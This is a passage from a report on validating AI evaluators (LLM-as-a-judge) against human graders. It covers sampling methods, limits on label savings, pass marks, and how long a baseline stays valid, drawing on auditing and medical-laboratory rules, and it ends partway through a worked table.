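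Some teams go further and send more of the labels to the bands where they expect people's marks to vary most. Liu and colleagues found larger gains from this in some datasets and losses in others. The losses came when the AI was confident about a band where human marks varied a lot, so the band received too few labels. Running a small pilot first to see where marks vary reduced the error for 17 of 19 systems on a task that checked whether cited evidence supported the answers, but it helped in only one of eight set-ups based on people's preferences. The 95% intervals calculated after such a pilot contained the true value only 88–94% of the time. A company without a statistician should probably just sample in proportion to the size of each band.

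The choice of method also depends on how long the company plans to use a baseline. If it draws new human labels for each estimate, stratified sampling or prediction-powered inference is more precise. When staff apply old labels to new months, the correction formula is safer. In the example where the share of good drafts fell to 70%, the formula gave the right answer. Prediction-powered inference with the old sample would give about 72%, because it carries over the old average gap between human and AI marks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports the same pattern in simulations. Neither method remains valid if the evaluator itself changes.

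### How many labels an AI can save

In the table, the AI's marks let the company use 200 human labels instead of 512, about 60% fewer. A reduction that large depends on the evaluator making far fewer mistakes than the assistant it judges. Here, the evaluator matches the graders on 93% of drafts, while the assistant gets 81% right.

Dorner and colleagues proved that AI evaluation helps less at the frontier, where a company wants to evaluate a new model that may be better than any available judge. If the AI evaluator agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model is right, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers the AI marks. Suppose a model gets 1 answer in 100 wrong, and its evaluator also makes 1 mistake in 100. At best, the evaluator flags the one bad answer and one good answer, so half of its flags are false and a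 person has to check them to find out which.

The AI evaluator's verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. Under the condition just described, r² cannot exceed one half, so the factor cannot exceed 2. If the evaluator makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. An evaluator that accepts every answer saves no human labels, even if its verdicts usually match the human ones.

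In practice the savings were often smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues measured the savings on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the set of paired chatbot answers that Norman and colleagues also used. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the evaluator's stated probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings slightly. The models in these tests are now old, but the proof does not depend on their age. It covers samples drawn uniformly at random and tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Larger savings are possible where judging is much easier, as it can be when a draft has to match a written refund policy.

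Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues report much larger savings in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, but they were estimating a different quantity, how closely AI judgments of search results match human ones. They drew results one at a time, got a human judgment for each, and stopped when the margin of error fell below 5 points. Grouping the results beforehand by the AI's label cut the number of human judgments by up to 85% compared with simple random sampling. They also considered grouping by the model's confidence, but the label was the best predictor of whether the AI was wrong.

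That saving is large because the AI was much more reliable for some labels than for others. The company's evaluator is correct on 96% of the drafts it accepts and 80% of those it rejects. With that difference, sorting by verdict would save only about 7% of the labels needed to estimate overall agreement, but it saves 61% of those needed to estimate the share of good drafts.

### One sample for several models

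Companies often use an evaluator to choose between two assistants. Labeling only one assistant's drafts and using the resulting sensitivity and specificity for both halves the number of human labels needed, but it assumes that the evaluator's error rates are the same for each assistant.

There are good reasons to doubt that an evaluator makes errors at the same rate for every assistant. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) reviews evidence that AI evaluators favour longer answers and those written by models from their own family. Suppose 81.25% of drafts from both assistant A and assistant B are good, but B writes more fluently and the evaluator rejects only 70% of its bad drafts, compared with 85% of A's. If the company labels only A's drafts and applies the resulting correction to both assistants, the same arithmetic as for the out-of-date baseline puts B ahead by 3.5 points.

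This error equals the share of bad drafts times the change in specificity, divided by J. In the example, it is 0.1875 × 0.15 / 0.80, or about 3.5 points. If the evaluator's J were 0.30, the same change in specificity would produce a false gap of more than 9 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much worse errors in a real comparison. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and a third language model, Mistral Large, marked the answers. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points ahead, but the raw AI marks put it 13 points behind, and the correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Mistral's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which means Mistral could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

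Separate labels for each model removed the confident mistake but did not produce a good estimate. The correction formula gave an interval from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 15 points was about three times the true gap, and its interval missed the true value.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model before sharing any labels, and reporting the difference with its interval. If the interval excludes zero, the company should not share labels. An interval that includes zero does not establish that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and their J values did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Checking for a difference also requires labels from both models, so the company loses much of the expected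 saving the first time. It might recover that saving later, once it has established that the evaluator treats the same models alike.

If a company knows what causes the difference, such as draft length, it can estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long drafts, correct each group's result and average them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes this extension. Each group needs enough labels of its own.

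### A pass mark based on how well people agree

A corrected average can be accurate even if the AI evaluator isn't good enough to decide which drafts go out. The gate therefore needs its own pass mark, and one option is to require the AI to judge drafts as well as another human grader would.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this into a procedure. At least three people mark the same 50 to 100 items. Suppose they are Ana, Ben and Carla. For each item, the company checks whether the AI's mark or Ana's agrees better with Ben's and Carla's, counting a tie for both. It then calculates the share of items on which the AI did at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana did at least as well as the AI. Because human work costs more, the company subtracts an allowance from Ana's share. The AI "wins" against Ana if its share is significantly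 higher than her reduced share. The company repeats this for Ben and Carla, with a correction for running several tests at once. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the graders, which here means at least two of the three.

Calderon and colleagues used an allowance of 0.1 when the graders were online crowd workers and 0.2 when they were experts, whose time is expensive. This makes the test more lenient on work that people considered important enough to give to experts. A smaller allowance also requires more items, typically 100 to 150 at 0.1.

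The generous allowance can let a poor evaluator pass when most items are good. Suppose three experts agree perfectly on 100 drafts, accepting 90 and rejecting 10, and the AI accepts everything. It ties with each expert on 90 drafts and loses on 10, so its share is 0.90. Each expert's share is 1.00, or 0.80 after the allowance, so the AI beats all three and passes without catching a bad draft. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for such lopsided data, and a company with few bad drafts should use it or set a separate minimum for specificity.

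*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, presents a test that avoids this problem and does not need the same people to mark every item. The test takes three human marks per item and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. It then replaces one of the three marks on each item, chosen at random, with the AI's and measures agreement again. The test repeats this on many random resamples of the items, and the AI passes if disagreement grows by no more than 10% in at least 95% of them. If the people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, and the AI may add up to 0.04. In the example of the three experts, the AI that accepts everything would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.47 and fail.

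Omar and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew whether the AI or the human graders were more accurate. The test passed 88% of the AIs that were better than the graders when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It passed fewer than 5% of those that were worse. They also ran 18 models on 20 real datasets. The models passed in 35% of model-dataset combinations with one standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17, so even a strong model should be tested on the task at hand. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly (0.90). Replacing one human mark with a model's lowered the agreement to 0.61 or less.

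Only one of these datasets, a set of small photographs, came with independent correct answers. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as an average person. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Comparison with people cannot reveal mistakes that people and the AI share. The test also becomes easier to pass when people agree poorly with one another. In the simulations, an AI that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. The company normally uses two graders, so it would also need a third mark on about 100 drafts.

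### Fixed limits and tolerances

The testing industry combines comparison with people and fixed numbers. In 2012, researchers at the Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, published an influential set of limits for essay-scoring software. Agreement between the software and human scorers, measured by a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human scorers. If two people reach 0.85, the software needs 0.75. The software's average score should also be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, because correlation does not show whether the software is harsher or more lenient overall.

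Fixed limits are easy to audit, and a company cannot lower them after seeing a disappointing result. But a limit of 0.70 doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. It may be stricter than necessary for sorting practice essays and far too lax for refusing someone a refund.

The other approach starts from a tolerance, the largest gap between AI and human judgments that the user will accept. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 20,000 drafts are bad, and managers accept up to 400 of them reaching customers. The evaluator must catch at least 1,600, which is a specificity of 80%. Suppose staff also have time to rewrite 900 good drafts unnecessarily. That is 5% of the 18,000 good ones, so sensitivity must be at least 95%. These are the pass marks from the start of the report, and managers can now debate them in terms of their effects on customers and staff time.

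These numbers hold only while one draft in ten is bad. With these pass marks, the evaluator accepts 17,500 drafts, of which 2.3% are bad. If the assistant gets worse and one draft in five is bad, an evaluator with the same sensitivity and specificity accepts 800 bad drafts, 5% of all those it accepts. The company can guard against this by also limiting the share of accepted drafts that are bad. Measuring that share takes fairly few human judgments, because every accepted draft in the sample counts towards it. With 300 accepted drafts, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points.

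### The chance of passing by luck

Whatever the pass mark, the result of a small test depends partly on chance. If the company requires the evaluator to match the graders on 90% of drafts, an evaluator that matches them on only 80% still has a 38% chance of getting at least 9 out of 10. If the company lets it try again with 10 new drafts after each failure, its chance of passing within three attempts is 76%.

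| True accuracy | Chance of 9 or more out of 10 | Chance of 180 or more out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 0.01% |
| 85% | 54% | 3% |
| 90% | 74% | 56% |
| 95% | 91% | over 99% |

With 200 drafts, the 80% evaluator passes about once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator whose accuracy is exactly 90% passes only a little more than half the time, and more drafts would not change that, because its score is about as likely to fall below the pass mark as above it.

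The company has to balance the risk of passing an inaccurate evaluator against the risk of failing an accurate one. If it wants no more than a 5% chance of passing an evaluator whose accuracy is 90% or lower, it must require 188 correct out of 200. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 95% would then fail about one time in five. Since staff take over the work after a failure, the company may prefer to pay for more labels, which reduce both risks.

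The company's actual gate needs even more labels than this suggests, because specificity depends only on the bad drafts. If one draft in ten is bad, a random sample of 300 contains about 270 good drafts and 30 bad ones. That is enough good drafts to estimate sensitivity to within 3 points, but with only 30 bad ones, the margin of error on a specificity of 80% is about 14 points. To reach the 80% pass mark, the evaluator has to reject at least 24 of the 30 bad drafts. An evaluator with a true specificity of 70% would pass 16% of the time, and one with a true specificity of 85% would fail 15% of the time.

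With 120 bad drafts, those risks fall to about 1% and 5%. A random sample would need 1,200 drafts to contain that many. Drawing extra drafts from those the AI rejected, with the weights described earlier, finds bad ones faster. But this helps less than the number of bad drafts found suggests, because specificity also depends on the bad drafts the AI accepted, which are still rare among the accepted drafts.

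### When the sample contains no serious errors

Some mistakes are too serious for an average to be enough. Suppose the company worries about drafts that reveal another customer's personal details, and graders find none in 300 drafts that the evaluator accepted. The usual formula then gives a margin of error of zero, which is wrong because the thousands of unchecked drafts could still contain such mistakes.

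If the true rate of such errors is r, the chance of seeing none in 300 drafts is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. So after seeing none, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n after no errors in n items. If the evaluator accepts 17,500 drafts a month, a 1% error rate would be 175 drafts with someone else's details in them.

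Graders would have to check 3,000 drafts and find no errors to bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000. For 1 in 10,000, they would need 30,000 drafts, which is more than the company produces in a month. A single error among the 300 drafts would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The rule holds only if graders notice every error. If they catch only 80%, the 300 drafts count as about 240, and the limit is 1.25%.

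Testing the evaluator directly on such errors takes far fewer labels. The company could collect or write 60 drafts with leaked details and mix them into the evaluator's normal work, with a safeguard to keep them from being sent. If the evaluator rejects all 60, then by the rule of three, its miss rate for such drafts is below 5%. If other checks show that the assistant leaks details in at most 1 draft in 500, then at most about 1 draft in 10,000 contains a leak that the evaluator misses. This figure holds only if the test drafts resemble the leaks that actually occur, which a random sample of any practical size cannot confirm.

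## When the baseline expires and what a failure triggers

A company that has paid for several hundred human marks will want to rely on the resulting baseline for as long as it safely can. It could set an expiry date, or keep the baseline until something relevant changes, such as the model or the mix of work. Financial auditors and medical laboratories have long had to decide when their checks expire, and most of their rules use both methods.

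### How long an auditor can rely on an old test

Auditors test a client's controls, which are the procedures that prevent or catch errors in its accounts. A typical control is a program that blocks payment of any invoice without a matching purchase order. Testing every control every year is expensive, so International Standard on Auditing 330 (ISA 330) lets auditors reuse earlier results within limits. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, publishes a national version with these rules:

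- If the control has changed in a way that makes the old result less relevant, the auditor tests it again in the current audit.
- If it has not, the auditor still tests it at least once in every third audit. With annual audits, one test can therefore serve for two further years.
- If the control guards against a risk that the auditor has classed as significant, the auditor tests it in the current period, whatever its history.

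Under ISA 330, an auditor who asks the client's staff whether anything has changed must also observe the control or inspect evidence. Similarly, if the AI provider emailed the company with 20,000 drafts a month to say that the model was the same, the company would still need to check for itself, for example by having the evaluator re-score some old drafts.

The rule on significant risks would give the company's evaluators different validity periods. An evaluator that stops drafts from revealing another customer's details needs a new baseline every period, while one that checks for a friendly tone can go longer. Auditors must also spread their tests out instead of testing everything in one year and nothing in the next two. If the company has separate evaluators for refunds, deliveries and insurance, it could likewise renew one evaluator's baseline each month. If all three run on the same model,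 a failure in one is an early warning about the other two.

A control can also stop working without changing, and under the AUASB text, auditors should consider whether a lack of change is itself a risk. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US, gives an example in *AS 2201*. A program written for a file of positive amounts is no longer effective once staff begin to post credits, which are negative. An evaluator written for questions about refunds has the same problem when the company starts to sell travel insurance.

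Neither standard accepts an absence of errors elsewhere as proof that a control works. A month with few customer complaints therefore shouldn't postpone a baseline's expiry, especially since customers may not know that a draft misstated the company's policy.

### Whether a hosted model counts as unchanged

For fully automated controls, the PCAOB allows benchmarking, which is more lenient than the three-audit limit. The auditor tests the program once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor confirms that the program has not changed and that the client still has effective controls over program changes, access and computer operations. The auditor can then conclude, without retesting, that the program still works.

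The baseline eventually needs renewing, but AS 2201 does not set a fixed interval. The auditor decides when by weighing the quality of the client's IT controls, any changes to the program, the timing of related tests, the harm errors would cause, and whether the business has changed in ways that affect the control. Benchmarking suits a program that the auditor can identify exactly, that rarely changes, and that has a reliable record of when it was last compiled.

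This works because an ordinary program handles identical inputs the same way. If it calculates interest correctly on one loan, it will do so on the next loan of that type, as long as nobody changes the program or its rate table. An AI evaluator's mistakes are harder to predict from a few cases, so its first baseline has to be much larger. Proving that the evaluator has not changed since then is the harder problem.

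The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software whose vendor does not let customers see or modify the source code. That restriction protects the baseline when the program is installed on the client's computers, because nobody at the client can alter it. But it weakens the baseline for a model on the provider's servers, because the provider can alter the model and the customer may not find out.

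How far the premise holds depends on how the company runs the model:

| How the company runs the evaluator | What it can verify | Can the old baseline carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's "latest" version | Very little, since the provider can replace the model at any time | No |
| A dated version on the provider's servers | The version name, but not the surrounding software | Partly, if the company regularly re-scores old drafts |
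| The company's own copy of the model | The model files, software and settings | Mostly, until the work or the human standard changes |

Even a dated version may not be fully stable, because the provider can change the surrounding software, as may have happened in Sunkavalli's study. Providers also retire old versions, which forces customers to switch on a date they don't choose. Whichever option the company uses, it has to log its own changes to the grading prompt, the written criteria and the policy documents the evaluator consults. These materials correspond to the table of interest rates in the auditor's example.

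AS 2201 also covers controls that an outside firm runs for the client. The auditor can use a report from another auditor who has tested those controls. A report that describes the controls but includes no tests of them is not evidence that they work. If a significant period has passed since the tests, the auditor has to ask about later changes, including notices from the outside firm, changes to its contracts and errors in its processing. An AI provider could supply a similar report on how it records and announces model changes. That would make the change trigger more reliable, but it would not show that the evaluator agrees with the company's graders.

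Auditing bodies are now reconsidering how these ideas apply to AI. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes ISA 330, has proposed revising it. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that the draft clarifies when auditors may use evidence from a previous period and adds guidance on how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls. The IAASB is taking comments until 15 December 2026. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) targets late 2027 for the final standards, which would apply to accounting periods starting about 18 months later.

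Auditors have similar doubts about the tools they use themselves. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) reports that roundtable participants found the existing standards sound but wanted more guidance on technologies that are opaque, change over time or give varying results. An AI evaluator that runs on a provider's servers can have all three properties.

### Daily controls and six-monthly checks

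Medical laboratories cannot assume their equipment is stable, because chemicals age and parts wear out. US regulations therefore combine a frequent, cheap check with a rarer, more thorough one.

The thorough one is calibration verification. Staff run samples with known values through the equipment, covering at least the bottom, middle and top of the range that the laboratory reports. Under the rules published on eCFR, they do this at least every six months, and also after any of these events:

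- a complete change of reagents, the chemicals used in the test, unless the laboratory can show that the change makes no difference
- major maintenance, or the replacement of a critical part
- an unusual trend or shift in the daily controls that staff cannot otherwise explain and correct.

The exception for reagents is useful for AI evaluators because some changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the grading prompt, are too small to justify several hundred new human marks. A company could keep the existing baseline if whoever wants to avoid the check shows, on a set of old drafts, that the change barely affects the verdicts.

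The frequent check is the daily run of known samples, which laboratories call controls. Staff must handle them the same way as patients' samples, and the controls must give acceptable results before the laboratory reports any results to patients. After staff change all the reagents, do major maintenance or replace a critical part, they run the controls again before resuming testing.

The company can copy this with an anchor set, a fixed set of drafts with stored human grades that the evaluator re-scores at intervals. Suppose the set contains 50 good drafts and 50 bad ones, and the evaluator must re-score them every morning before it may release anything. Normally one or two verdicts differ from the day before. If an overnight update cuts the evaluator's specificity from 85% to 70%, it will accept seven or eight more of the 50 bad drafts than the day before. The company can then stop the evaluator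 that morning, without collecting new human grades.

Laboratories that use calibration material as a control must also take it from a different batch than the one they used to calibrate the equipment. Similarly, the anchor set should not contain drafts that the company used as examples when it wrote the grading prompt, because an evaluator may keep grading those correctly after it has become worse at grading other drafts.

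The anchor set can only supplement the human baseline, because its drafts stay the same while customers' questions change. It is most useful for catching an abrupt change in the evaluator between baselines.

### Medical AI that changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI mainly by requiring review when a device changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software the manufacturer wants to retrain every few months, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance.

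The manufacturer submits what the law calls a predetermined change control plan. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommended that the plan describe each intended change, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, and assess its benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan would name the test data and the minimum accuracy. The manufacturer can release the retrained software without another application if it passes, but should not release it if it fails.

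The company could use the same approach when its provider announces a new model version. Before it arrives, staff would write down how many fresh drafts the new version has to mark, which pass marks apply, and how long the old version will keep running. They would then have less room to adjust the test in favour of a version they already want to use.

Ageing is harder to regulate because a device can become less accurate while its software stays the same, for example when a hospital buys new scanners or its patients change. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers describe how they would monitor performance after release. In September 2025, it asked the public how best to detect declines in performance in practice and what should trigger a response. Neither document proposed a fixed date for retesting every AI device. The approach to planned changes is therefore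 a more useful model for the company, which has to set its own time limit.

### Calculating a validity period

One way to set the time limit is to ask how long the evaluator could get steadily worse before it exceeded the company's tolerance:

validity period in months = (tolerance − observed gap − sampling margin) / fastest plausible drift per month.

Suppose the gap is the difference between the share of drafts that the AI accepts and the share that people accept, and the company will tolerate a gap of up to 5 percentage points. The latest baseline found a gap of 1 point, with a sampling margin of 2 points, so the true gap could already be 3 points, which is 2 below the limit. If the gap could grow by up to half a point a month, the baseline is valid for 2 / 0.5 = 4 months.

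A larger sample reduces the margin and leaves more room for drift. The next table assumes that the AI wrongly rejects 4% of all drafts and wrongly accepts 3%, which produces the 1-point gap.

| Drafts marked by people | Sampling margin | Validity period | Drafts marked per month of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 4 points | None | – |
| 300 | 3 points | 2 months | 150 |
| 670 | 2 points | 4 months | 170 |
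| 2,700 | 1 point | 6 months | 450 |

Going from 670 drafts to 2,700 quadruples the work but adds only two months, and even an unlimited sample would last no more than eight months. The number of marks per month is lowest when the sampling margin takes up two thirds of the room left after subtracting the observed gap. In this case, that means a margin of about 2.7 points, which requires about 380 drafts every 2.7 months. Medium-sized samples at short intervals are therefore cheaper than occasional large ones, unless each check has high fixed costs, such as hiring and training graders. Frequent checks also reveal unexpected problems sooner.

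The difference in acceptance rates makes a convenient example, but it can hide serious mistakes. In the earlier case, an update cut specificity from 85% to 70%, which doubled the number of bad drafts that reached customers. Yet the gap only moved from 1.25 points in one direction to about 1.6 in the other, well within the tolerance.

The company should therefore make the same calculation for specificity, using the distance between the observed figure and the pass mark. Suppose the evaluator rejects 27 of the 30 bad drafts in a random sample of 300. Its observed specificity of 90% is 10 points above the pass mark of 80%, but the sampling margin is nearly 11 points, so the formula gives no validity period. With 120 bad drafts and the same observed specificity, the margin falls to 5.4 points. If specificity could fall by 1 point a month, the baseline would then last about four and a half months.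 The three-month period in the company's original gate is therefore hard to justify with only 300 drafts.

The speed of drift is the hardest number to estimate. If two baselines three months apart found gaps of 0 and 1 point, the best estimate of drift is a third of a point a month. But each baseline has a margin of 2 points, so the margin on the difference is about 2.8. The gap could have grown by as much as 3.8 points in three months, or 1.3 a month. At that speed, the validity period in the first example falls from four months to about one and a half.

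A new evaluator has no track record, which is a good reason to start with a short period and lengthen it as results come in. New York does something similar for people who screen cervical smears. Laboratories there limit how many slides each person may examine in a day and reassess that limit at least every six months. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) shortens the interval to three months during a person's first year with a semi-automated screening device. The changes the department proposed to these standards in August 2026 would not alter either interval. Because the reassessment determines only how many slides a person may read, and not whether they may read any, it is a precedent for checking a new arrangement more often but not for blocking evaluation altogether.

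The formula also assumes gradual drift, but a new model version can use up all the room overnight. In the example where specificity fell to 70%, about 560 more bad drafts reached customers each month. If the drop came just after a check that was valid for four months, about 2,250 extra bad drafts would go out before the next check. If the update were equally likely to come at any time in the four months, the average would be about 1,100. Halving the period would halve these numbers, but stopping the evaluator when the version changes would prevent nearly all the harm. The calendar limit would then be needed only for slow drift and unnoticed changes.

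### Whether expiring certificates improve work

Requiring people to renew a qualification is costly, and the evidence that it improves results is mixed. The American Board of Internal Medicine issued lifelong certificates until 1990, then switched to certificates that last ten years. This created a natural comparison between doctors of nearly the same age who worked under different rules.

JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, published two comparisons in December 2014. Gray and colleagues, several of whom worked for the board, compared 956 doctors certified in 1991, who had to renew, with 974 certified in 1989, whose certificates were lifelong. They counted hospital admissions for conditions that good outpatient care can often prevent, before and after the first group had to renew. Annual admissions rose from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 patients in the first group and from 37.0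 to 61.4 in the second, so the requirement made no clear difference to admissions. Costs grew more slowly in the group that had to renew, by $167 per patient a year, or about 2.5%.

Hayes and colleagues studied 105 doctors at four hospitals for military veterans, comparing the 34 who held lifelong certificates with the rest on ten measures of primary care, such as blood pressure control. They found no significant difference on any measure, but with only 34 doctors in one group, the study could have missed a small effect.

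A 2018 study by Gray and colleagues looks more favourable, but it compared doctors who renewed their expiring certificates with those who did not, rather than doctors under different rules. Among patients with diabetes, 58% of those whose doctors had renewed received the recommended two blood sugar tests a year, compared with 54% of the others. Doctors who choose to renew may already be more conscientious, so the study cannot show that renewal caused the difference. The 2014 comparisons had less of this problem because the year a doctor was certified determined which rule applied.

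These results are a weak argument against expiring baselines for AI. Recertification is supposed to improve doctors partly by making them study, but an AI evaluator doesn't get better because a test is coming. A baseline helps only if it detects that an evaluator has become worse and the company then acts. The studies could not isolate the effect of catching and acting on a decline, because they compared groups of doctors rather than the same doctors before and after they lost a certificate.

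A renewal test may take a lot of effort without measuring what matters in daily work. The human baseline has an advantage here because its sample comes from the evaluator's actual work, while a doctors' examination uses invented cases. The board has moved towards more frequent checks. Since 2022, it has let doctors answer 30 questions every quarter for five years instead of taking a long examination.

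### From a failed check to a suspension

US laboratory rules treat a failed control and a failed smear reader very differently. If a control fails, the laboratory has to hold its results until staff have dealt with the problem. A person gets several chances. Each year, as eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* sets out, everyone who examines smears takes a test with ten slides and needs 90% to pass. The consequences then escalate:

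| Result | What happens |
|---|---|
| First failure | A second ten-slide test within 45 days; the person keeps working normally |
| Second failure | Extra training, and someone re-examines every slide the person reads until they pass a 20-slide test |
| Third failure | The person stops reading smears at once and needs 35 hours of education and a passed 20-slide test to return |

Allowing three tests protects good readers from losing their work after one unlucky test, but it is slow to stop bad ones. The real scoring penalises serious mistakes more heavily, but if each slide counted equally, a reader who judges 95% of slides correctly would fail all three tests about once in 1,800 attempts at the sequence, while one who judges 80% correctly would do so less than a third of the time.

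An AI evaluator does not need protection from immediate suspension. It loses no income while suspended, and the company can give it a larger test to reduce the effect of chance. Its mistakes also spread much faster than one human reader's. The company should therefore treat a failed baseline like a failed laboratory control and stop automatic release at once.

The middle step for smear readers is still useful. After a failure, the evaluator could keep marking drafts while a person checks every draft before it goes out. The graders should not see the evaluator's marks, for the reasons given earlier. The company would lose the labour savings but quickly collect the human marks needed to find the fault.

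If staff suspect that the evaluator failed by chance, they can mark more drafts, but they should count the old and new results together, because each fresh attempt gives the evaluator another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the evaluator rejects 22 of 30 bad drafts in the first sample and 25 of 30 in the second. The second result alone (83%) would pass, but the combined result of 47 out of 60 (78%) would not. Staff also need to set the size of the second sample in advance, so that they cannot keep adding drafts until the total passes.

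A missed check should have the same effect as a failed one. A laboratory that does not take part in a proficiency test scores zero. It can ask for an exception only if it had suspended patient testing during that period, gave notice in time and took part in the previous two tests. By the same reasoning, the only good excuse for an expired baseline is that the evaluator was switched off. If being too busy to mark drafts were enough, the evaluator could run without a current baseline whenever the workload was highest.

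### Keeping the service running

A company can easily stop an evaluator only if it has already decided who will take over the work. Suppose a person needs three minutes to check a draft. Checking all 20,000 drafts each month would take 1,000 hours, or about seven full-time employees. If the company can spare only two, they can check around 6,000. Managers have to decide in advance which customers get an answer first and what the others receive, perhaps a notice of delay or a link to the written policy. Without such a plan, they will be under heavy pressure to overrule the baseline requirement the first time it stops the evaluator.

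Returning to human grading does not always improve quality by much, either. In the earlier example with planted drafts, the graders rejected 80% of the bad ones. If an evaluator fails because its specificity has slipped from 82% to 78%, a single person working quickly may do no better. When it has fallen to 50%, the case for human grading is much stronger. The company might therefore prepare two responses:

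- After a narrow failure, the evaluator handles only low-risk drafts, such as confirmations of delivery dates, while people check the rest. The low-risk drafts need a passing result of their own, since good results on easy work may have hidden the problem in the overall figure.
- After a clear failure, or any failure on a serious risk such as leaked personal details, the evaluator releases nothing.

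New York's workload limits are a similar partial measure, since a laboratory adjusts how many slides a person may read based on that person's results. If the company still has access to the previous model version, it can also switch back. That works only if the new version caused the failure, the old version's baseline has not expired, and the mix of work is the same.

Any repair the company makes changes the evaluator, which then needs a new baseline. That baseline must use new drafts, because staff will have adjusted the prompt until it handled the old ones correctly.

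### How far back to look

A failed check also raises doubts about work that has already gone out. When a laboratory's controls fail, eCFR requires it to evaluate the patient results from the failed run and all others since the last acceptable one. The review therefore starts from the last good check. If the company checks its evaluator only once a quarter, a failure puts up to 60,000 drafts in doubt. If it also runs an anchor set each morning, and the failure shows up there, only about 670 drafts are in doubt. This is probably the best practical argument for frequent automatic checks, which cost little and greatly reduce the work to review after a failure.

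The anchor results set that limit only for changes the anchor set can detect. If the baseline fails while the anchor results look normal, the new drafts or the graders' standard may have changed, and the company has to go back to the last human baseline. It can sometimes narrow the period by having people mark a small sample from each past week. A product launch or a change to the grading instructions may give a more precise date.

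After a failure, people need to review only the verdicts that change on re-scoring. Suppose the company finds that specificity fell from 85% to 70% two months ago. Since then, the evaluator has judged 40,000 drafts and accepted about 33,000, of which about 2,250 were bad. The company restores the old version, confirms on fresh drafts that it works as before, and has it re-score every draft the faulty version accepted. The old version rejects about 1,125 of the 2,250 bad drafts, along with some good ones. People review these rejected drafts and write to the customers who received a wrong answer.

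The other 1,125 bad drafts will go undetected, because the old version would have accepted them too. The company tolerated that error rate before the update. For leaked personal details or refused insurance claims, it might want to search further, for instance by having people read every accepted draft on those subjects.

Some errors justify searching further back even if every control has passed. When a laboratory finds a cancer or a serious precancerous change in a smear, it must re-examine all the patient's normal smears it still has from the previous five years. If it finds a significant mistake that affects the patient's current care, it must tell the doctor and issue an amended report. Similarly, if the company finds one draft containing another customer's details, it could search past drafts for similar leaks.

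The company can do any of this only if it has kept the drafts, the verdicts, the date of each verdict and the version of the evaluator that produced it, along with a list of everything that relied on those verdicts. It can send a customer a correction after a wrong reply, but a rejected applicant may already have gone elsewhere, and a student may have missed a university place. The validity period should be shorter for decisions that are harder to reverse, because a review months later may come too late to help the person affected.

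## Finding out what has drifted: the evaluator, the cases or the human standard

After a failed check, the right repair depends on whether the evaluator, the cases or the graders' standard has changed. The fresh sample that revealed the failure cannot separate these causes, because it compares today's evaluator with today's graders on today's drafts. To separate them, the company has to keep something fixed:

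| What the company does | What stays fixed | What a change reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator re-scores an anchor set | The drafts and their stored human grades | Evaluator drift only |
| Today's graders re-grade old drafts without seeing the old marks | The drafts | Standard drift |
| The graders and the evaluator both mark a fresh sample | Nothing | The total gap, whatever its cause |

### Splitting a six-point gap

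Suppose that in January the evaluator accepted 82% of a random sample of drafts and the graders accepted 80%. In June, on a new sample, the evaluator accepts 86% and the graders accept 78%. The gap between them has grown from 2 points to 8. The company now has the current evaluator and the current graders mark January's drafts again.

| | AI accepts | People accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January's drafts, marked in January | 82% | 80% | 2 points |
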